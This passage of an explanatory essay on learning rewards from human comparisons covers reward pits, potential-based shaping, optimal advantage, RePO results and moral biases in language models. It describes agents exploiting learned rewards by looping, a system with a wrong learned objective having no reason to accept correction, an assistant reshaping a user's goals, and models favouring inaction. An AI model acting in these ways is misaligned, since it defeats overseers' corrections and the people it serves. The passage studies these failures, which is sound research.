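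Their tests with human annotators are more informative. The researchers told the annotators to judge only the outcomes visible in the clips, but they looked ahead anyway. In Pong and Breakout, they prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In games that require exploration, they favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere promising. This produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and useless behaviour.

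### Distortions that leave the best policy unchanged

Not every reward for progress is harmful. Marklund and colleagues recall a simulated cyclist from 1998 that was rewarded for getting closer to its destination and learned to circle it indefinitely. Circling would have earned no net reward if riding away had been penalized as much as riding closer was rewarded.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked this idea out in 1999. In their method, potential-based shaping, a designer gives every state a number called its potential and adds a bonus to each move:

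bonus = γ × potential of the new state − potential of the old state

Here γ is the discount factor. Over a long run the bonuses cancel, apart from the potential of the starting state, which no policy can change. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, but the bonuses can still speed up learning by rewarding progress. In an earlier example, the bonus for entering the shop and the equal penalty for leaving it made no difference to the woman's behaviour for the same reason.

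In the three-state environment, suppose the intermediate state has a potential of 50, the other two have 0, and γ is 1. The system gains 50 when it enters the intermediate state and loses 50 when it leaves. While it stays, it gets no bonus and earns −1 a step as before, so moving on is still best. The earlier credit of 50 trapped the system because the system collected it again at every step.

Human feedback may be closer to this harmless kind. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that people comparing two clips judge how far the decisions in each fall short of the best available ones. The negative of this shortfall is called the optimal advantage, which is 0 for a best action and below 0 for any other. A learner that mistakes it for the reward still gets the optimal policies right, because a best action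 is always available and no action gives more than 0. The optimal advantage is also what remains of the true reward when a designer uses each state's true value as its potential.

The table compares four learned rewards in the three-state environment, with M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01. All numbers are averages per step.

| What the learner treats as the reward | Staying in the intermediate state appears to earn | Pursuing the final goal appears to earn | What the system truly earns |
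|---|---|---|---|
| The true reward | −1 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| The true reward, but with 50 for the intermediate state | 50 | 10.3 | −1 |
| The value of each state, counting the common state as 0 | 979 | 19.3 | −1 |
| The optimal advantage | −10.8 | 0 | 9.8 |

Value and optimal advantage lead to opposite results, but they can produce the same data. If both clips start in the same state and the outcome of every move is certain, someone who judges where a move leads will make the same choices as someone who judges how far it falls short of the best move. Marklund and colleagues study a learner that attaches the reward to being in a state, so the system can collect it by staying there, while Knox and colleagues study one that attaches it to taking an action in that state. Designers therefore have some control over whether a means becomes an end.

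### Why approximation spoils the guarantee

The guarantee requires the best action in every state to score exactly 0, but a learner can only estimate the scores. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine the overall level of those estimates, because adding the same number to every score leaves all the predicted choices unchanged.

In a task that can end, the overall level of the reward affects when a system should stop to maximise its total. A system that can repeat a loop for a positive total reward does best by never finishing. If every loop has a negative total, it does best to finish as soon as it can, even when it ought to continue. An assistant whose learned reward was too high by 0.1 a step could keep someone on a programme for giving up crisps long after they had given them up.

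Knox and colleagues compared two ways of using the learned scores in 1,080 runs on small grids. One system treated them as rewards and maximised their total over time, while the other took the action with the highest score. The results differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of these the better system could be predicted from the best available loop. Adding the steps after the end of a task to the data, with a reward of 0, brought the best scores closer to 0 but not all the way. Marklund and colleagues cite this work as evidence that approximate advantages perform poorly, while Knox and colleagues conclude that the mistake is "not ruinous" on average. The results support the milder conclusion, but a designer who doesn't know which loops exist can't tell whether a particular system is safe.

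This may also explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has for chatbots. Knox and colleagues point out that developers usually train a chatbot as if each reply were a separate task. The chatbot then has no loop to exploit, and picking the reply with the highest score is the right way to use an optimal advantage. A model trained to maximise the total of such scores over a long task would lose this protection.

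Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, extend the idea to models that reason in steps. Their method, RePO, treats a person's choice between two partial answers as a judgement of how far each falls short of the best way to proceed. It also accounts for how the model that wrote the answer would probably have continued. They prove that a shaping term that depends only on the text so far does not affect this shortfall. With the usual approach, a developer must make an assumption about that term.

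With a Qwen model of 1.7 billion parameters, RePO won 36.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after a correction for length, compared with 23.9% for direct preference optimisation, a common way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. But KTO, a method that builds loss aversion into its model of human feedback, came close with 34.7%, and it beat RePO on Arena-Hard by 30.4% to 27.1%. These benchmarks measure how good the answers are, so the results don't show whether RePO stops a means from becoming an end.

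### Faulty reasoning or a changed goal?

Researchers can read the learned reward directly in a three-state environment, but they can't read a language model's goals this way. This makes the behaviour described in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) hard to classify. The paper's first study compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. In moral dilemmas, the models had a stronger omission bias, usually favouring doing nothing over acting.

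A second study, with 490 people, confirmed the omission bias. Cheung and colleagues also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a tendency the people did not share. Rewording a question could therefore change a model's advice even when the physical action was the same.

The habit of answering "no" looks like faulty reasoning. Suppose someone asks a model whether to report a colleague's fraud, and then whether to keep quiet about it. A model that answers "no" both times isn't pursuing any consistent goal, and better reasoning would reveal the contradiction.

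The omission bias is harder to classify, because many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and some philosophers defend this view. A model that recommends inaction however the question is worded may have learned to value inaction, either from human writing or from raters who like cautious answers. If so, better reasoning would make the model apply the principle more consistently. The altruism looks even more like a goal, and most people wouldn't call it a bias.

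Researchers could ask about each dilemma in both wordings and have the model check its own answers for conflicts. Any conflict that disappears probably came from faulty reasoning, while one that remains could reflect the model's goals or an error it can't detect. Researchers would also need to vary the layout, because Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that answers could change when they relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Some of the moral preferences that earlier researchers attributed to models may therefore have come from the format of the test.

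The classification affects what a developer should do about the behaviour. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that many biases serve people well in most circumstances, so developers have to decide which ones they want a model to have. Training a model to stop answering "no" to both versions of a question repairs its reasoning, but training it to favour inaction less may change its values. People who think causing harm is worse than allowing it could reasonably object to that change.

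### When the person's own goals change

None of these mistakes changes what the woman herself wants, unless the assistant's actions influence her. If it kept her cupboard full of crisps for years and she developed a lasting taste for them, the assistant would have made its inference true by acting on it, and its records would show that she was satisfied.

An assistant could turn one of a user's means into an end. Suppose she starts counting her steps for her health, and the assistant congratulates her on the total every evening. She may come to care about the total itself, and walk on a sore ankle to increase it. She would then have a new final goal, which she would probably have rejected when she began.

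Something similar seems to have happened to all of us through evolution. Marklund and colleagues mention that biologists often explain built-in desires for food and play this way, since they are only indirectly related to reproductive fitness. The appeal of salt and fat presumably began as a means to survival. The assistant can't tell from that history whether the woman now values crisps for their own sake.

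### When a wrong goal stays correctable

A system with the right objective has a reason to correct its faulty reasoning, because better reasoning serves its goal, but a system with the wrong objective has no such reason to correct the objective. The system in the intermediate state is performing perfectly according to its learned reward, and if a programmer made it move on, that reward would fall from 50 to 10.3 per step.

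The system has a reason to accept correction only if it treats its learned reward as evidence about what people want, not as a settled goal. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) illustrate this with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A genie unsure what the king wanted could have asked whether he meant to include food.

Uncertainty about what people value helps little if the system never asks them. Suppose it gives a 50% chance that people value the intermediate state at 50, and a 50% chance that the state's reward is −1. If it has to decide without asking, it expects to do better by staying, which is worth 24.5 a step on average. If it asks first and gets a correct answer, it can expect 29.9.

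The annotator's answers must also be able to reveal the mistake. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation of the learned reward only when they froze the feedback. When comparisons continued during training, the annotator could mark down useless behaviour once it became common. But in most of those runs, the annotator was a program that knew the real score. A person who looks ahead might keep rewarding a robot that seems to be heading towards a goal.

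More comparisons of the same kind won't help a learner that assumes people never look ahead, since Theorem 2 already assumes unlimited data. The learner has to allow that someone may value a thing only as a means, and then look for evidence of whether they also value it for its own sake. Alice's assistant could ask whether she would still choose the vegetables if the ice cream were just as healthy.
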